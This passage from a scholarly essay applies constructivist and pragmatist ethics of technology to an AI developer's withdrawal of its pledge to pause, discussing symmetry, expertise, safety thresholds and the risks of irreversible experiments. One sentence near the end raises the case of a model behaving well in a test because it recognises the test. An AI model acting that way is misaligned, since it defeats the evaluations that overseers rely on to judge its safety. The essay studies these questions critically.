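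Constructivists usually said that their relativism was only a rule of method. Aibar insisted that it did not commit them to the view that all technologies are equally acceptable. Yet he also wrote that disputes over technology are conflicts between different rationalities, not between truth and falsehood, and that nobody has a privileged position from which to assess a technology objectively. These are claims about the world, and researchers can't establish them by declining to take sides. Some disputes do involve a false claim. For example, a filter either blocks a particular request for a nerve-agent recipe or lets it through, even if people disagree about how much blocking is enough.

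### Winner's objections

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known case against this restraint in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), which he adapted from a presidential address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology. He praised constructivists for bringing empirical rigour to the study of technology and for questioning the sharp line between the technical and the social, but asked what they had given up in exchange.

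He thought, for example, that constructivists showed how people had constructed an artefact but almost entirely left out the consequences of technical choices. A study of why Anthropic dropped its pledge could likewise end on the day the new policy took effect. A researcher who claims only to explain the decision can fairly stop there, unless the effects influenced later decisions that the study also covers. But the study would then be of little use to anyone judging the decision by expected harm, who would need to know whether rivals went on to weaken their own safeguards.

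Winner also objected to the idea of "relevant" social groups. He argued that researchers who follow the people with a say in a design will discount the experience of those it affects who never had a say. He wanted to know which matters never reach the agenda. This objection applies even to a researcher who passes no verdict, because a group's absence can be part of the explanation. Silva and Oduro found that most frontier developers' safety frameworks contain no threshold for discrimination. A researcher who interviews only the people who wrote the frameworks may learn why the threshold for biological weapons is set where it is. To learn why there is none for discrimination, the researcher would have to look for people who might have asked for one and find out why they had no influence.

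Winner also objected that constructivists watched the manoeuvres of particular actors and neglected deeper economic and cultural patterns. This too is an objection to the quality of the explanation. Two rival companies may negotiate their safety policies differently and still shorten their tests because both depend on investors who expect rapid growth. Detailed studies of the negotiations would make the two cases look unrelated. But those who appeal to a deeper pattern must still show how it affected the decisions, because "capitalism" or "Western culture" can be used to explain almost any outcome.

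Finally, Winner objected that constructivists offered no moral or political standpoint from which to oppose a course of technological development. He thought that by setting such questions aside, they in effect took a political stance and viewed existing injustices with "precision equanimity". This criticism is unfair to a single study, since an epidemiologist who counts road deaths without comment hasn't approved of them, but it has more force against a whole field. The few researchers who have studied a developer closely may know the most about how it makes its safety decisions. If they all refuse to say whether those decisions were acceptable, the public has to rely on the company and on critics who know less.

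### Can a researcher treat every interpretation alike?

The Dutch philosopher Hans Radder had raised a more basic difficulty in 1992, in *Normative Reflexions on Constructivist Approaches to Science and Technology*. He argued that nobody can in practice treat all interpretations as equally valid. Suppose one employee tells a researcher that Anthropic had made detailed preparations for a pause, and another says that nobody had ever taken the idea seriously. The researcher can report both statements. But to explain why the company changed its policy, the researcher has to stop treating them as equally valid, and either decide which is closer to the truth or find a third account that makes sense of both.

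Radder's argument is decisive against equal validity, but the symmetry rule requires only equal scrutiny. A researcher can ask both employees the same questions, compare their answers with emails and calendars, and conclude that one of them was mistaken. That conclusion is factual and doesn't yet favour anyone's view of whether the company should have prepared for a pause.

Critics also suspected constructivists of following an undeclared norm. By taking seriously claims that established science had dismissed, constructivists seemed to be siding with the underdog. If so, they were presenting a moral preference as a method. That preference may be admirable, but readers can assess it only if the researcher admits to it.

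### Replies to Winner

Mark Elam answered Winner in 1994, in *Anti Anticonstructivism or Laying the Fears of a Langdon Winner to Rest*. The title recalls "Anti Anti-Relativism", a lecture in which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz attributed attacks on relativism largely to fear of where it might lead. Elam drew on the philosopher Richard Rorty, who described people who hate cruelty but accept that they have no final proof to offer someone who doesn't. On this view, constructivists can be politically committed without the firm foundation that Winner seemed to want. That is a good answer to anyone who suspects them of having no values, but it doesn't explain why they should keep those values out of their published work, where readers could examine them.

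In 1996 Vicky Singleton, a feminist scholar who had studied Britain's cervical screening programme, was suspicious of talk about what people "should" do. There is good reason to be suspicious, because a researcher who tells a clinic how to improve its screening has to assume some view of what screening is for, and the women, doctors and laboratory staff involved may not share it. But a researcher who avoids the word "should" leaves other people's uses of it unchallenged. The screening programme already tells women that they should attend, and Anthropic's policy contains many statements about what developers ought to do.

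Aibar replied to Winner most directly. He thought Winner wanted either a philosophical "magic wand" or a class of moral experts to advise people caught up in disputes over technology. In Aibar's view, weaker groups usually know their own interests and ideas well but lack the practical means to act on them, and constructivists can help by showing that the course of technology isn't fixed. He argued that if people without technical training have shaped technologies in the past, nothing in principle prevents others from doing so. He added that there is no single right moment for democratic control, because people can reopen a settled design at any stage if they put in enough work.

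Aibar also argued that constructivism had more practical use than Winner allowed, because technological determinism still dominated public life even if few scholars defended it. Determinism is the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people want, and governments used it to justify leaving decisions to experts. Talk of an unstoppable AI race is a current example of determinism. A researcher who documents that a company considered slowing down, and could have done so, removes one excuse for going ahead.

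But showing that a practice could have been different does not establish who ought to change it, or in which direction. The February 2026 rewrite is an awkward case for Aibar's argument because the developer itself reopened a settled safety practice. Companies usually have more money and staff for this work than the public does. Aibar acknowledged that groups differ greatly in power and that most disputes don't end in democratic agreement. He also needed the premise that weaker groups deserve more influence, which he took for granted. He conceded that constructivists were still paying too little explicit attention to political and evaluative questions, and that their research might become purely academic if this continued.

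### Are neutral researchers captured by one side?

Scott and colleagues came to the underdog question after each of them had tried to study an ongoing controversy without taking sides and had been drawn in.

Pam Scott studied the Australian Animal Health Laboratory. The government's research organisation, CSIRO, wanted to import live foot-and-mouth virus for the laboratory, and farmers feared an outbreak that would close their export markets. CSIRO let Scott see its files on condition that she cleared anything she wrote with it, and then constantly challenged her interpretations. The laboratory's opponents circulated her papers and invited her to address farmers' groups. One supporter of the laboratory called one of her papers a "mischievous beat-up".

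Martin had much the same experience with fluoridation. He interviewed 11 leading supporters in Australia and six leading opponents, then sent them all a draft article. Five opponents commented on it. Only two supporters responded, and neither wanted any connection with the article. When he later asked for comments on a book manuscript, all three opponents he approached gave them, but only four of 12 supporters did.

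Evelleen Richards studied the dispute over the claim by the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that very large doses of vitamin C could help to control cancer. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic had found no benefit. Pauling and Cameron gave her an office and several months with their private correspondence, while the editor of the journal that published the trials said he was too busy for an interview. Cameron told her that he could have written her paper himself. A Mayo Clinic oncologist praised her analysis of the case for vitamin C, but called her similar analysis of conventional cancer research a diatribe. Richards eventually intervened in the dispute herself by criticising a US government draft report for treating the two sides unequally.

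The three researchers concluded that a symmetrical study is "almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility". Treating both sides equally raises the standing of a claim most scientists reject and lowers that of the accepted view. Both sides can see this, so the weaker one welcomes the researcher and the stronger one becomes hostile.

Collins (1991), in *Captives and victims*, thought this description almost entirely right. He had studied parapsychology, the investigation of supposed psychic powers, with Trevor Pinch, and parapsychologists had used the work to support their cause. But he denied that this made trying to be neutral pointless. He argued that researchers can be neutral in their methods while knowing that their findings will help one side more than the other. They can defend themselves against a charge of bias by showing how they did the research, but they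 can't control how others use it. He also warned that sociologists who call their own work partisan make it easier for governments to dismiss unwelcome findings about poverty or unemployment.

Martin, Richards and Scott (1991), in *Who's a captive? Who's a victim?*, replied that a method is hard to separate from its effects. A symmetrical approach affects who will talk to the researcher, and therefore what evidence the researcher has. A researcher who knows that symmetry usually helps the less credible side isn't being neutral in choosing it. They added that money and careers influence which methods researchers use, and that an appearance of neutrality may impress mainly other academics.

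The point about access matters most for a study that makes no claim to judge, because it concerns the quality of the evidence. Unequal access can make the more cooperative side look worse. Richards noticed that her account exposed the private motives of the vitamin C camp, whose letters she had read, while their opponents' motives stayed largely hidden. At an AI developer, former employees might hand over their emails while managers offer only approved statements. The researcher can report who refused to take part, as Martin did, and check the remaining accounts against independent records.

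Their argument about the choice of method is weaker. Researchers can foresee whom a method will help without choosing it for that reason. A doctor who tests a drug knows that a negative result will please the manufacturer's rivals, but knowing this doesn't make the trial partisan.

Martin (1998), in *Captivity and Commitment*, complained that several scholars had misread the original article as advice to support the underdog. He and his colleagues had never given that advice, and had written about scientific credibility, not wealth or power. If dying smokers sue a tobacco company, for example, the company has more money but less scientific credibility, so a symmetrical study will probably help the company. Martin had faced a similar choice over repetition strain injury in Australia, where most scientific authority in the 1980s supported the workers who said their jobs had injured them. He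 and Gabriele Bammer judged that a constructivist study was more likely to help the companies and governments that wanted to keep compensation payments low.

Martin's correction answers part of the charge that constructivists secretly favour the underdog, since anyone who really aimed to help the powerless would avoid symmetry in such cases. The generalisation rests on a few case studies, several of them by the people who proposed it, and these are not enough to support "almost always".

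In AI, a symmetrical study could help either side. If independent scientists broadly agreed that a model was dangerous and only its developer disagreed, equal treatment would probably help the developer. If the developer held all the data and its critics had only suspicions, it would probably help the critics. Others can also use a study for purposes its authors did not pursue, as when the study by Ahmed and colleagues helped prompt a proposed code of research norms.

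### Reconstructivism

By 2002, some STS scholars wanted to keep the constructivists' methods but drop their reluctance to make recommendations. Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues, including Martin, called this approach reconstructivism in *Science Studies and Activism* (2002). Reconstructivists accept that people negotiate science and technology and that the outcome could have been different, then ask how to remake science and technology for a more democratic, sustainable or just society. Woodhouse and colleagues quoted Patrick Hamlett's remark that it is a "small step" from saying that people construct technologies to asking how they should construct them, which groups to include, and when to reopen a settled question.

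Asking these questions may be a small step, but answering them requires a bridge premise. Woodhouse and colleagues stated theirs openly, and included democracy, environmental sustainability and social justice. They expected these aims to conflict sometimes and didn't require every reconstructivist to rank them the same way.

They also argued for what they called thoughtful partisanship. Most professional experts outside universities work for companies, or for governments that tend to side with business. Problems that mainly affect poorer people therefore get less expert attention, and society makes worse decisions because it overlooks them. An expert who works for a neglected group is more likely to notice something new than one who joins a side that already has plenty of experts. The argument depends on facts about who employs experts, and on the view that decisions improve when more interests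 get a proper hearing. It gives experts no reason to misreport their findings.

Partisanship in this sense can be quite mild. At the mild end of the range that Woodhouse and colleagues describe, Steven Yearley drew on his research into computer modelling to recommend that public bodies consult people when they set a model's objectives as well as when they run it. At the more activist end, Sharon Beder's research on Sydney's sewage system revealed that pollution had been covered up and helped to start a large environmental campaign. Most AI researchers who recommend better documentation or wider consultation are close to Yearley's end, even if they don't think of themselves as activists.

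Reconstructivists also drew attention to "undone science", meaning socially useful research that nobody does, often because no group has both the money and the interest. STS had gaps too. Woodhouse and colleagues cited Wesley Shrum's count, in which only three of 366 articles in two leading journals dealt with agriculture in less-developed countries. They admitted that nobody has a formula for the correct balance of research, so an accusation of imbalance can never be conclusive.

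This limitation is serious in AI safety. Silva and Oduro found few safety papers on either race or catastrophic risks, so someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about engineered pandemics could each cite this count as evidence of undone science. To decide which gap to fill first, they would have to compare how much each harm matters.

Research on AI policy has taken up these questions. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) noted in *Regulating AI* that SCOT does not prescribe which groups should shape technology, and that reconstructivists took up the question and argued for giving marginalised people a central role. They studied 18 reports by AI committees in US states and found that the committees emphasised benefits over risks. This finding is descriptive and would interest someone who thought the committees too cautious as much as someone who thought them careless.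 They recommended broader inclusion, which fits the view that the committees were careless, although they acknowledged that neither policymakers nor researchers have an ideal perspective.

Krohn (2006), in *Deliberative Constructivism*, also proposed moving from empirical analysis to practical advice. He reasoned that people can observe and adjust the standards they use to justify their claims, even if those standards depend on culture.

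### Expertise and doubts about critique

Other scholars worried less about neglected groups than about the damage that distrust of science could do. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Robert Evans argued that STS had shown why laypeople sometimes deserve a place in technical decisions, but not where participation should stop. They proposed limiting participation to people with relevant expertise, whether gained through experience or formal training. After the Chernobyl accident, for example, sheep farmers in north-west England knew things about grazing on the fells that government scientists had ignored. On Collins and Evans's account, this knowledge made the farmers experts on part of the problem, whereas a celebrity with strong opinions about radiation would not qualify.

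Applied to AI, the proposal would give contractors who read disturbing text all day and know which kinds the filters miss a say in whether a filter works, but it would not give the general public one. However, people who bear a risk may also claim a right to refuse it, whether or not they know anything about filters. Collins and Evans left such questions to politics, so their theory can help us choose evaluators but not determine how much risk is acceptable.

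The sociologist Michael Lynch agreed that STS needs normative perspectives but objected to a general theory of expertise. He preferred to judge case by case and to blur the boundary between the researcher's categories and those of the people under study. This approach avoids forcing unlike cases into one scheme, but it also makes it easier for a developer to dismiss an unwelcome judgement as specific to another company.

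Bruno Latour expressed the sharpest doubts about his own field in *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004). He quoted a Republican strategist who had advised politicians to stress the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour had spent much of his career showing how much work it takes to make a fact certain, and he feared that people who wanted to delay action were now using similar arguments. He urged critics to debunk less and do more to protect and bring together the things people care about. His worry fits Scott and colleagues' generalisation, because climate change deniers had less scientific credibility and much to gain from equal treatment.

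AI developers could use constructivist findings in a similar way. A company that wants no binding thresholds might cite a study showing how much Anthropic's staff negotiated over the definition of one. The finding wouldn't justify that position. Legislators negotiate speed limits too, and a driver can still break one. Researchers can point out this mistake while staying neutral about where the limit should be.

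In 2017, the journal editor Sergio Sismondo denied that STS bore any responsibility for "post-truth" politics and considered the field's debates about expertise irrelevant to it. Collins, Evans and Weinel rejected his view in *STS as science or politics?* (2017). Whether constructivists helped cause distrust of science is a historical question, though politicians had little need to learn from sociologists how to doubt inconvenient facts.

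In *What STS and Philosophy of Science Can Offer Each Other*, Havstad and Brown suggested dividing the work between the two fields. They credited STS scholars with accurate accounts of how scientists work, but thought that these accounts alone don't make it easy to tell when something is a problem. For example, Latour had shown that a serious critic of a laboratory's claim eventually has to build a better laboratory, which makes disagreement very expensive. Whether that is a fault depends on what science is for, so Havstad and Brown turned to philosophers such as Helen Longino. Longino argued that a scientific community is objective to the degree that it has recognised channels for criticism, shares standards, responds to critics and spreads intellectual authority equally among qualified members. Havstad and Brown thought that she paid too little attention to money and equipment, but they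 kept the form of her advice, which is that if scientists want objectivity, they need to provide these conditions.

Advice in this form would suit a researcher who studies AI developers and is reluctant to moralise. A developer that claims to want reliable safety tests needs critics who can repeat them. If only the developer has the computing power and access to the unreleased model needed to repeat them, it has a problem by its own standard. The researcher doesn't have to say that reliable tests matter more than speed, so a company that cared only about speed could accept the whole analysis and change nothing.

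Some STS scholars now ask about the goals themselves. In *Mapping public values in AI safety research*, a paper for a 2026 conference, O'Donovan, Stilgoe and colleagues ask where the AI race is heading and whether public money should support a different destination. They set out to combine publication counts with qualitative evidence to find out which public values AI safety researchers express and how they describe society's needs. They also aim to compare the direction of innovation with what societies need. Coders could identify the values in the papers without sharing them, but the comparison requires someone to decide what societies need and whether, for instance, preventing a rare pandemic should come before preventing everyday discrimination in housing.

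## How pragmatists tried to supply the missing standard

### Dewey on valuation

John Dewey thought people could test a value in much the same way as they test a belief, a view he set out most fully in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He argued that people begin to deliberate when something has gone wrong or is missing and they can no longer rely on habit. They form an "end-in-view", an aim that guides their next steps. As they pursue it, they discover what effort and sacrifice it requires and what else it brings about, which gives them reasons to keep the aim, change it or drop it.

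Dewey distinguished prizing a thing, or holding it dear, from appraising it, which means judging it together with what people must do to get it and what follows from having it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to make more. Liking pork is fine, but the villagers value the meal without considering the houses they destroy. A manager at an AI developer who prizes a fast release makes a similar mistake if nobody works out what testing was skipped to achieve it.

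Ten years earlier, in *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), Dewey had drawn a related distinction between the satisfying and the satisfactory. To call something satisfying is to report that somebody enjoys it, whereas to call it satisfactory is to judge that it still deserves approval once we understand its causes and effects. This resembles the distinction between acceptance and acceptability. For Dewey, research into causes and effects is therefore already part of evaluating a practice.

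On this view, Anthropic's pledge to pause was a hypothesis. Anthropic says the policy pushed staff to build safeguards, but that its thresholds proved ambiguous and created little wider agreement about the risks. A Deweyan would approve of revising a policy in light of such results, but would also ask whether Anthropic drew the right lesson. Ambiguous tests are a reason to build better tests or start them earlier, but they don't show that pausing is a bad response to a clearly identified danger.

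Morton White attacked this way of getting from facts to obligations in *Value and Obligation in Dewey and Lewis* (1949). He compared Dewey's idea of the desirable with a thing's real colour. A scarf is really red if it looks red under normal conditions. Similarly, White read Dewey as saying that an aim is desirable if people still desire it under suitable conditions, such as knowing its causes and effects. But nobody has a duty to do anything because a scarf is really red, so White asked why an aim's being desirable in this sense should create a duty.

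A Deweyan can reply that people facing a real problem already care about many things and need to find out which course of action serves those concerns. This describes most decisions fairly well, but it doesn't help when well-informed people want different things. An investor and a biosecurity researcher could know everything about the pledge and still disagree about how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

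### The 2004 proposal

Keulartz and colleagues offered a standard for such disagreements. They began by arguing that STS lacked norms and that applied ethics suffered from "technology blindness". They noted that a reader would not find "technology" in the latest edition of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard handbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. They thought ethicists treated technology as either a neutral tool or a threat, and so failed to notice that a technology can change the values people use to judge it.

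The contraceptive pill was their main example. Because it was reliable, people began to plan when to have children, and came to expect every pregnancy to fit the plan. The pill reduced unintended pregnancies, but according to research they cited, people became less willing to accept those that still occurred, and the annual number of abortions did not fall. Someone who had judged the pill in advance by the attitudes of its first users would have missed this.

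Keulartz and colleagues also criticised two common arguments about human cloning, which they thought forced a new technology into an old moral framework and cut the debate short. Supporters claimed that cloning was nothing new, since parents had already accepted similar risks with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Opponents claimed that a first step would lead inevitably to disaster.

As pragmatists, they rejected three positions:

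- **Foundationalism**, the search for principles that nobody could ever have reason to revise.
- **Dualism**, the belief in fixed divisions such as that between facts and values. They accepted these distinctions as tools that people draw when an inquiry needs them.
- **Scepticism**, the view that without certainty we know nothing. Following Peirce, they held that people need reasons to doubt as well as reasons to believe.

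They also proposed a moral touchstone, because these rejections alone are not enough to decide what to do. Consequentialists judge an action by the collective happiness it produces, and deontologists judge it by binding moral norms. Pragmatists, they wrote, should judge it by "peaceful cohabitation and fruitful cooperation". They called this a regulative ideal, meaning a goal that guides people even though limited time, money and intelligence prevent them from fully reaching it.

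The pragmatists wanted ethicists to attend as much to the process of moral inquiry as to its results, and as much to discovering new answers as to justifying existing ones. Combining these two distinctions gave them four tasks.

| | Results | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Justification** | Give arguments for or against a course of action | Keep public debate fair |
| **Discovery** | Imagine possible futures and find new concepts | Help people with deep disagreements to coexist |

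Keulartz and colleagues meant to add to applied ethics, not replace it. They thought arguments and fair debate would usually be enough for familiar problems, but that new problems called for the tasks in the bottom row.

### The four tasks and the pledge to pause

An ethicist justifying a course of action works rather like a lawyer. The earlier arguments about expected harm, promises and consent are examples of this, and so is casuistry, in which people compare a hard case with easier ones. Suppose an airline promises to ground its planes if it finds cracks in the wings, then drops the promise because its rivals keep flying. Hardly anyone would excuse it, because grounding the planes would protect its passengers whatever the rivals did. Now suppose a country promises to stop fishing for cod if the stock falls, then drops the promise because other fleets would take the fish. This is easier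 to excuse, since keeping the promise might not save any cod. In its defence, Anthropic treats the pledge like the fishing promise. A critic can answer that Anthropic, like the airline, would itself be operating the dangerous machine.

To structure the debate, the ethicist would ask who has a stake in the pledge and whether the existing institutions give those people a fair hearing. The February 2026 rewrite does badly on this test because people outside the company had no formal role in approving it. Anthropic could publish drafts, invite objections and answer them before a change took effect, though a company can also use a consultation to win support for a decision it has already made. Drawing on Michel Foucault, the philosopher Paul Thompson argued that people always speak partly for strategic reasons. He concluded that we can have only a provisional idea of what a fair debate looks like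 (summarised in Keulartz, 2004, *Introduction*).

Keulartz and colleagues borrowed Dewey's idea of dramatic rehearsal, in which people imagine in detail where different actions might lead, for the task of imagining futures. An ethicist who did this for IVF might notice the new family relationships it makes possible. One woman can carry another's fertilised egg, so a child can have two genetic parents, a woman who carries the pregnancy, and two parents who bring the child up. Keulartz and colleagues thought bioethicists had discussed the embryo at length but given these relationships far less attention.

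A rehearsal of the pledge would start when a test result crosses a threshold. Someone has to decide whether to believe the result and who may stop the training run. Customers may leave, staff may want to join a rival, and a government may ask for access to the model. The company might find that nobody has the authority to end a pause, or that it needs a category between carrying on and stopping. Anthropic later used such a category when it delayed training its next model. A rehearsal can't predict whether rivals would wait, but it can help a company identify what information it would need.

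Conflict management is for disagreements that argument doesn't resolve. For these, Keulartz and colleagues suggested replacing sharp boundaries between categories with differences of degree. In Dutch nature reserves, managers had released horses and cattle of domestic descent. Animal protectionists considered them domestic animals that needed individual care, while ecologists wanted to treat them as wild. Treating wildness as a matter of degree gave both sides something to discuss, such as how quickly to reduce extra feeding. Keulartz and colleagues admitted that the same approach had failed with embryos. When people redefined an embryo as a "potential person", each side reinterpreted the phrase in its own favour.

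Amodei's proposal to slow AI development without stopping it also treats caution as a matter of degree instead of setting a boundary. This might satisfy someone who thinks each extra week of testing reduces the risk a little, but it did not satisfy Häggström, who compared AI development to driving in fog and thought the driver had to stop.

Common-ground dialogue is an alternative when degrees don't help. The participants set aside their core convictions and look for narrower points of agreement. American opponents and supporters of legal abortion tried this and found that both sides wanted fewer unwanted pregnancies. Anthropic and its critics might likewise agree on independent reviews of the company's risk reports while still disagreeing about pauses. Such an agreement would be worth having, but it could distract from the question that matters most to people who expect a catastrophe.

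### The exchange in *Techné*

The four philosophers had developed their approach in a 2002 book, *Pragmatist Ethics for a Technological Culture*. In 2004 the journal *Techné* published three responses and a reply from the book's editors.

One critic was Hans Radder, who had also criticised the constructivists. Radder (2004), in *Pragmatism, Ethics, and Technology*, insisted on separating a norm's force from the fact that people accept it. A contributor to the book had tried to explain sustainability through evolutionary survival. Radder answered that evolution includes extinction as well as survival, and that nothing in nature makes one better than the other, so the history of evolution gives nobody a reason to live sustainably. Similarly, a safety practice may survive among AI developers because it is cheap, so its survival doesn't show that it is good.

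Radder also noted that the book's contributors did not allow every experiment. Those who favoured an experimental attitude to IVF apparently ruled out turning children into commodities. Another contributor wanted environmental managers to experiment within a participatory democracy. Radder concluded that the approach changed the emphasis of ethics without allowing people to try whatever they liked. In both examples, a moral limit preceded the experiment.

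Keulartz, Korthals and colleagues (2004) focused their reply, *Pragmatism in Progress*, on universal norms. They opposed "universalism-from-above", in which philosophers lay down norms without studying practice or inviting objections. They defended "universalism-from-below", in which people develop a norm to deal with a local problem, find that it works elsewhere, and may eventually write it into an international agreement. They cited a treaty on the genetic resources of food plants, which many countries had signed after long negotiations.

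The pragmatists separated the claim that existing practices support a norm from the claim that practices should support it. Only the first is an empirical finding. In the AI industry, other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which looks like a norm spreading from below, but the Future of Life Institute later reported that the largest developers had weakened important commitments. If the norm is only what companies' practices support, companies can abolish it by abandoning it together. Anyone who objects has to argue that practices should support the norm, which can't be established by counting the companies that follow it.

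The second critic, Colapietro (2004), objected to the ideal of "equal coexistence". Keulartz and colleagues had argued that communities with conflicting ideas of the good life cannot reach consensus, and cannot compromise without betraying their convictions, so they should coexist as equals, each accepting that the others may be reasonable. *The Pragmatic Turn* called this conclusion "distressingly unpragmatic". For Colapietro, a pragmatist should discover the limits of agreement by trying to reach it, probably after several failures, and shouldn't fix the terms of coexistence in advance either.

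Keulartz and colleagues agreed that only experience could show where these limits lie, but kept their distinction between consensus and compromise. People reach a consensus when they agree on an action and the reasons for it, and a compromise when they agree only on the action and everyone gives something up. Suppose a developer and its critics settle on a three-month delay. This is a consensus if both think the tests need three months, and a compromise if the critics wanted a year and the developer wanted no delay. Colapietro's advice is better for this dispute, because nobody can know before negotiating whether a critic would regard three months as progress or as a betrayal.

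Keulartz and colleagues used the idea of a "boundary object" to explain how people cooperate without consensus or compromise. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer developed the idea in a study of a California zoology museum, where many different groups had to cooperate. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise. A capability threshold could be a boundary object. Engineers might use it to plan tests, investors to estimate delays and governments to draft laws.

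However, Keulartz and colleagues added that no single group fixes a boundary object's meaning for the others or controls their access to it. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research doesn't meet this condition, because Anthropic alone defines the threshold and holds most of the evidence about whether a model has crossed it. A threshold that several developers, governments and outside evaluators maintained together would come closer to meeting the condition.

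They also treated metaphors as boundary objects. The pragmatist Donald Schön had described how metaphors lead people from "is" to "ought", often without their noticing. Planners who see a slum as a disease will want to cure it, while those who see it as a natural community will want to protect it. Similarly, "the AI race" suggests that developers shouldn't pause, because a runner who stops loses. Schön explained how people reach such conclusions, but his explanation doesn't make the conclusions sound. He advised people to keep other frames in mind while acting on their own. Someone who pictures developers as climbers tied to one rope, for example, will see more sense in waiting.

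The third critic, Pitt (2004), disputed the idea that technologies contain norms. In *Ethical Colonialism*, he argued that the idea mistakenly extended moral standing to things, and he placed norms in people's decisions instead. He claimed that a Catholic researcher had developed the contraceptive pill to help women with irregular cycles become pregnant, so if the pill contained any norms, they were those of a male-dominated tradition. Pitt's history is incomplete, because Margaret Sanger and Katharine McCormick supported the research to get a contraceptive, but his point that one object can serve opposite purposes still holds. Radder agreed that norms disappear or change when an artefact moves to a different human context.

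Keulartz and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the gap between what a designer intends and what happens. Their example was a speed bump, which makes drivers slow down but also delays ambulances. They found it useful to call such things moral agents in some contexts, although they agreed that things lack the kind of moral value people have and that people decide when to describe them as agents. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, argued that technological practice contains at least two kinds of norm, one about what engineers ought to do and another about artefacts. For example, "this alarm ought to sound" can be true even though nobody would blame the alarm for staying silent.

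Both observations are useful for judging a safety practice. One company's software might block a model's release until a safety officer approves it, while another's releases the model unless the officer objects. The two officers may be equally careful, but if both are ill on launch day, only the second company releases its model. A researcher who studied only the officers' values would miss this difference. The managers who chose the software are still responsible.

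### Is the touchstone derived or assumed?

The proposal supplies a bridge premise, roughly that people ought to prefer practices that help them live together peacefully and cooperate fruitfully. Observation alone can't establish this. Researchers would find plenty of successful cooperation among price-fixing companies, and could find it among developers that had agreed to hide their accidents. To exclude these cases, Keulartz and colleagues also had to require that everyone concerned have a say, which is itself a moral standard.

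Pragmatists could answer that nobody needs to derive the touchstone from neutral facts. On Peirce's view, people begin with the convictions they have and revise them when they find a reason to. A critic who rejects peaceful cooperation therefore has to explain what is wrong with it. This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but in giving it pragmatists concede that the touchstone is a premise they bring to their observations, although experience may later lead them to change it.

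The touchstone may also be incomplete. People who aren't yet born can't cooperate with anyone alive today, but a catastrophe could prevent them from existing or leave them a ruined world. Radder noted that one of the book's editors claimed that all animals deserve serious moral consideration. That claim is hard to derive from a standard of cooperation, since a laboratory mouse isn't a party to the agreement.

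The touchstone can be used to argue both for and against withdrawing the pledge. Broken promises make cooperation harder, which counts against withdrawing a commitment that others relied on. But Anthropic's defenders could argue that a company that paused alone would lose its influence over rivals and governments, and so lose the chance to arrange a joint slowdown. Research into how rivals and regulators responded could help settle which effect was larger.

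Pitt proposed two maxims, "consider the consequences" and "the community is the ultimate arbiter". He asked what should happen when leaders ignore their people or subvert an election, and admitted that he didn't know. Keulartz and colleagues disagreed with Pitt about using consequences to test metaphors, and preferred to judge a metaphor by whether it made cooperation easier. A comforting metaphor could pass that test even if it led everybody to underestimate a danger.

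### When an experiment can't be repeated

Trial and error works best when the errors are survivable. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who want regulation grounded in pragmatism, relied on the fact that most AI failures so far have been correctable. But the lack of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence than it may seem that future failures will be correctable too.

Suppose each release of a powerful model carries the same independent probability *p* of an irreversible catastrophe. The probability of getting through *n* releases safely is

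(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each release has a 1% risk of catastrophe, the probability of getting through 50 releases without one is about 61%. If a company has made 20 releases without a catastrophe, its record can't rule out a risk of almost 14% per release by the usual statistical standard, because a risk that high would still produce 20 safe releases 5% of the time. To show by this method alone that the risk was below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 safe releases. Real releases also differ from one another, and if models become more capable, the safety of earlier ones is even weaker evidence about later ones.

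In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey contrasted irreversible acts with imagined ones, writing that "an act tried out in imagination is not final or fatal." A developer can also learn from simulations, tests in isolated computer systems and minor accidents. These reduce the need to learn from disaster, provided the minor accidents resemble the disaster people fear. This kind of learning would fail if a model behaved well in a test because it recognised the test.

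The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel asked which real experiments people may carry out. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he called a technology experimental if people have so little experience of using it that they can't yet judge its risks and benefits from experience. He listed 16 conditions for introducing one responsibly, and based them on the principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Several bear directly on the pledge:

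- **The experimenters can stop and are willing to.** The new policy makes Anthropic's willingness depend largely on its competitors.
- **They contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can.** If state attackers copied a model, which RAND thought nobody could yet reliably prevent, Anthropic could stop using it but could not make them stop.
- **They scale up gradually.** Whether Anthropic's promised wait of 14 days is long enough depends on how quickly testers can find a subtle fault.
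- **Democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment.** The company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are not such bodies.
- **Those exposed can withdraw.** Customers can cancel a subscription, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic.
- **Harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation.** Neither is possible for people who die in a catastrophe.

Under either version of the policy, training and releasing models that could cause a catastrophe does not meet all of this list's conditions for responsible experimentation. The old pledge did better on willingness to stop but gave outsiders no more power to approve or refuse. A defender of AI development could answer that few technologies would satisfy every condition, and that refusing the experiment also harms people. This makes the expected benefits relevant, but it doesn't remove the objection that people bear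 a risk they can't escape.

Van de Poel's conditions support Radder's argument that an experiment needs limits from outside it. A pragmatist could reply that medical ethics developed through experience, including revulsion at Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners, so the limits on a new experiment may be lessons from earlier ones. This explains how people arrived at the conditions, but no one can wait for a global catastrophe to learn which conditions AI developers should have followed.

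### Asking questions inside the laboratory

Pragmatists also developed ways for researchers to examine their aims while they work. Erik Fisher, Roop Mahajan and Carl Mitcham proposed one in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), which divides technological development into three stages. Governments and companies choose which research to support in the "upstream" stage. Buyers and regulators deal with the finished products in the "downstream" stage. Researchers carry out the work in the "midstream" stage, and their many small choices about materials and methods affect the finished products.

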